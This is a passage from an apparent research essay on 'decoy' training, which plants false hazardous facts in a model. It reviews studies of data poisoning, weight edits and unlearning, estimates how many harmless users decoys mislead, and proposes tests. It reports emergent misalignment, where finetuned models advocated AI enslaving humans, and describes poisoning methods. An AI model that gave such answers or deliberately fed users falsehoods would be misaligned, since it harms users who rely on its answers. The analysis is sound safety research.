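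These results make it unlikely that decoys ruin a model's chemistry in general, but they are much weaker evidence about whether decoys corrupt a few facts. Suppose a chemistry course covers 10,000 facts, decoys corrupt 10 of them, and an exam tests 100 facts chosen at random. The chance that the exam tests none of the corrupted facts is about 0.999^100, or 90%. If it does test one, the score falls by at most one percentage point. MMLU's college chemistry section has only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points.

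Studies of medical misinformation show how large this blind spot can be. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, trained copies of GPT-4o on either good or harmful answers to questions about patients. The copy trained on harmful answers recommended vaccination in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% for the copy trained on good ones, and recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60.2%, compared with 0.5%. On three standard medical exams, however, the harmful training changed eight of the nine scores by less than four points and lowered the ninth by 6.5 points.

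In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues put the misinformation into pretraining data, which makes their study closer to SDF. They replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but still matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical models.

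Direct edits to a model's weights give similar results. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of the weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into Llama 3 8B one at a time, including some about chemistry, biology and medicine. The model's average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.3 points.

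A narrow change can still have wide effects that such tests miss. Chen and colleagues also inserted single sentences expressing a stereotype about gender. With one editing method, the share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on questions about gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% on questions about race, while the general scores barely moved. A stereotype may spread more easily than a false oven temperature, so decoys probably wouldn't have an effect this large.

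### The side effects of erasure

Erasure with RMU, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, visibly damages the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues used an early version of RMU to erase hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and reported these MMLU scores. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Yi-34B, before | Yi-34B, after |
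|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |

Both models lost nearly all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students need. The finished version of RMU also greatly lowered scores in virology and computer security. In a separate experiment, the team used RMU to erase two legal subjects from Zephyr-7B, and its score in jurisprudence, a subject they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Erasing physics lowered the mathematics score by about five points. Li and colleagues chose not to erase hazardous chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

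Part of the problem is the retain set, the text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set taught the model the dangerous material again. The training therefore included little text from which the model could learn to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

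Decoy training may be more precise, since each document covers one falsehood. The unchanged chemistry score fits this idea, but it can't fairly be compared with RMU's virology score, because ricin and methamphetamine are tiny parts of chemistry, whereas the biology forget set covered a large part of virology. A fair comparison would require training a model on decoys about virology and then testing it on virology.

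The two kinds of damage also affect users differently. A student who asks an RMU-treated model about viruses may get gibberish and look elsewhere. A decoy would hurt the student's exam score less, but the student could end up with a confidently stated error in their notes.

### Spread to related beliefs and decisions

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests spread more directly. The researcher trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on documents about one of three absurd claims: the bad baking tips, an invented dwarf planet, and mathematics that gives different results in different places. The researcher then used truth probes to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each model represented various statements as true.

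In the 3B model, the baking documents raised the average rating of related statements by 0.27, although the documents had not taught those statements directly. In the 8B model, that average fell by 0.02, even though the rating of the planted claim rose by 0.38. The mathematics claim did spread in the 8B model, raising ratings of related statements by 0.16. Ratings of unrelated statements also changed in the 3B model but stayed mostly stable in the 8B model. Each set had only 20 statements, so these differences are uncertain.

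The false documents also weakened the general distinction between true and false. The table shows the probes' average ratings in the 8B model for 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China".

| Training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Baking claim | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet claim | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
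| Mathematics claim | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Conversations about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The 8B model represented true statements less clearly but hardly came to represent false ones as true. In the 3B model, the ratings of false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. In the last row, correct mathematics narrowed the gap about as much as the false documents did, so some of the effect may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

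A change in activations affects users only if it changes what the model does. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared eight models trained on false documents with copies trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the planted answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game called Guess the Capital, where factual answers determined which card to play, the false training raised choices of the planted answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. This suggests that a planted falsehood affects a model's decisions much less than its direct answers.

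But in the same experiment, the models passed the direct questions about some facts and still leaned towards the planted answer in their decisions. Accuracy in the game also dropped by more than those decisions could explain. A developer who tested a decoy model only by asking it simple questions could miss both effects.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models lost the inflated number of arrests but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson. The wording alone could cause this, even when the training text kept the number at 24. Decoy writers therefore have to check everything their documents imply, because a harmless user may receive a background claim instead of the intended falsehood.

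Studies differ on how widely planted facts affect a model's behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed a model's attitude when researchers asked about those subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in later tasks. Slocum and colleagues found much more spread, but their tasks usually required the planted fact, such as a temperature needed in a program for a smart oven. That probably explains much of the difference. If so, the harmless users most at risk are those whose work depends on the falsified fact, even if they never ask about it directly.

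### Bad advice and broader misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced similar behaviour by training models on bad medical advice. Their most affected models gave such answers up to 40% of the time.

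Decoys also involve training on bad technical information, so a developer could fear the same effect, but there is an important difference in who gives the information in the training examples. In assistant-style training, a user asks for help and the assistant replies with something harmful. The model learns to produce these replies, and it may also learn that the assistant is careless or malicious. In document training, a cookery column recommends 450°F as good advice, and no assistant gives a user harmful advice. A model that later repeats the temperature is giving what its training presented as the best available answer.

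Betley and colleagues' control experiment supports this explanation. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not misbehave broadly, so the apparent intention behind the answers mattered more than their flaws.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also provides some evidence for this. Training on liberal or conservative conversations affected a model's behaviour on a later task about gender bias, but training on documents did not. The conversations and documents covered different subjects, however, so format may not fully explain the difference.

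Planting decoys through documents therefore seems unlikely to make a model malicious, although Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety score fell slightly after such training. The risk is greater for methods that train the assistant itself to give false answers, as in *Fool's Gold* or O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with incompetent replies, because a model that has learned the real recipe but is trained to give a ruined one is much closer to a programmer who hides flaws in a customer's code.

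### A million questions

Even if a decoy never spreads, it can mislead harmless people who ask about the falsified fact. How many people it misleads depends mostly on how rare attackers are. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a model receives a million questions, each from a different person, and 100 are malicious. Refusals stop 95% of the malicious ones, so 5 attackers get through and receive decoys. Suppose also that 0.1% of the other 999,900 questions are answered with a decoy. About 1,000 harmless people then receive false information, or 200 for every attacker who does.

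In general, if a share *m* of questions is malicious, a share *p* of those gets past the refusals, and a share *h* of harmless questions gets a decoy, the number of harmless people misled for each attacker is

(1 − *m*)*h* / (*mp*).

Refusing more attackers makes this ratio worse, because fewer remain for the decoys to mislead. If only 1% of malicious questions got past the refusals, the model would mislead one attacker and still mislead 1,000 harmless people. For the original ratio to be one to one, *h* would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.0005%, or one harmless question in 200,000.

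Whether decoys are worthwhile depends on more than the ratio. Stopping one biological attack could justify misleading many thousands of students. But most attackers would fail anyway, and some would recognise the decoy, so the average benefit of misleading an attacker is much smaller than the harm of a successful attack. The damage to harmless users also varies, since some will check the answer or never use it.

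Clinicians are among the people with the most to lose from decoys. A doctor treating a suspected poisoning might ask how quickly symptoms appear, and the answer could be wrong if the decoy's universe context included false symptoms to stay consistent. Biosafety staff ask how accidents happen so that they can prevent them. One of the four decoys in the 2025 experiment was about breaking into a high-containment laboratory, and false information about such laboratories could also mislead someone responsible for securing one. Students are probably the largest of these groups, and they know too little to notice an error.

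If the model refused to answer, a doctor would lose only the few minutes needed to call a poison centre, but a doctor who believed a decoy would have no reason to call. A teacher might also copy the false answer into course notes, where it could mislead people who never used the model. If the notes appeared online, future models could learn it too.

Wang and colleagues' evaluation included one of the standard tests for unnecessary refusals, but none of the tests they listed measured how often harmless questions received a decoy.

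### Protecting harmless users

The simplest protection is to keep the model's refusals, as Wang and colleagues did, so that decoys only affect the questions it doesn't refuse. If the model refused 90% of the 1,000 harmless questions in the example, 900 people would know that it had withheld something and only 100 would receive false information. But refusing that many harmless questions would partly defeat the purpose of a less restrictive model. Refusals also work best on questions that look dangerous. The kitchen manager's question about safety rules doesn't look dangerous, so the model would answer it.

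A developer could also falsify only facts with few legitimate uses. In the secret cake example, the developer would falsify the cake's exact resting time but leave the general behaviour of starch alone. Li and colleagues thought that developers could remove knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes without much effect on medical countermeasures, but that most cybersecurity knowledge was useful for both attack and defence. Biology may therefore offer better candidates for decoys than cybersecurity. Choosing them would take experts in both the weapon and the ordinary science, since a weapons specialist might not realise that a toxicologist needs a particular detail.

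Developers might help to contain the falsehood by training the model on accurate documents about neighbouring subjects, such as bread and custard, alongside the false cake recipe. But Li and colleagues' trouble with their retain set suggests that text too close to the protected subject might weaken the decoy by giving the model clues to the truth.

Finally, the developer could give vetted users a clean model, as Li and colleagues proposed for erasure. The developer would have to verify these users' identities and intentions. This would work well for a laboratory that uses the model every day, but it would do little for a nurse with one urgent question or a student without an institution to vouch for them. Neither would apply for access unless they knew that the ordinary model might mislead them. If vetted users asked 80% of the affected questions in the example, 200 harmless people would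 still receive decoys.

### Testing the questions near a decoy

The disagreement is mostly about *h* and how far errors spread, and researchers could measure both. They would first plant decoys about a harmless specialist subject, such as cheese-making. Experts would then write questions ranging from the falsified facts and their practical consequences to the rest of the field and unrelated fields. Multiple-choice exams could miss the most serious errors, so experts would grade full answers and completed tasks, without knowing which model had produced them.

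The researchers would need to compare the decoy model with the original model, a model trained on the same number of accurate documents about the same subject, and a model with the protected facts erased. The accurately trained model would separate the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of extra training, as Tian and Rizoiu did. If the decoy model made more errors than the accurately trained one on questions far from the falsified facts, the damage would have spread. If the extra errors were limited to those facts, the developer could concentrate on the people who need accurate answers about them.

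To estimate *h*, a developer would need a sample of real user questions with identifying details removed. It could run each question through the original model and the decoy model, use another model to pick out answers that differ in substance, and have specialists check those. It would also have to run the original model twice, because its answers vary even without decoys. If none of 30,000 randomly chosen harmless questions received a false answer because of the decoys, the developer could be about 95% confident that *h* was below 0.01%. In the example, that would still allow up to 100 misled people for every 5 attackers, so a developer with very few attackers among its users would need a much larger sample.
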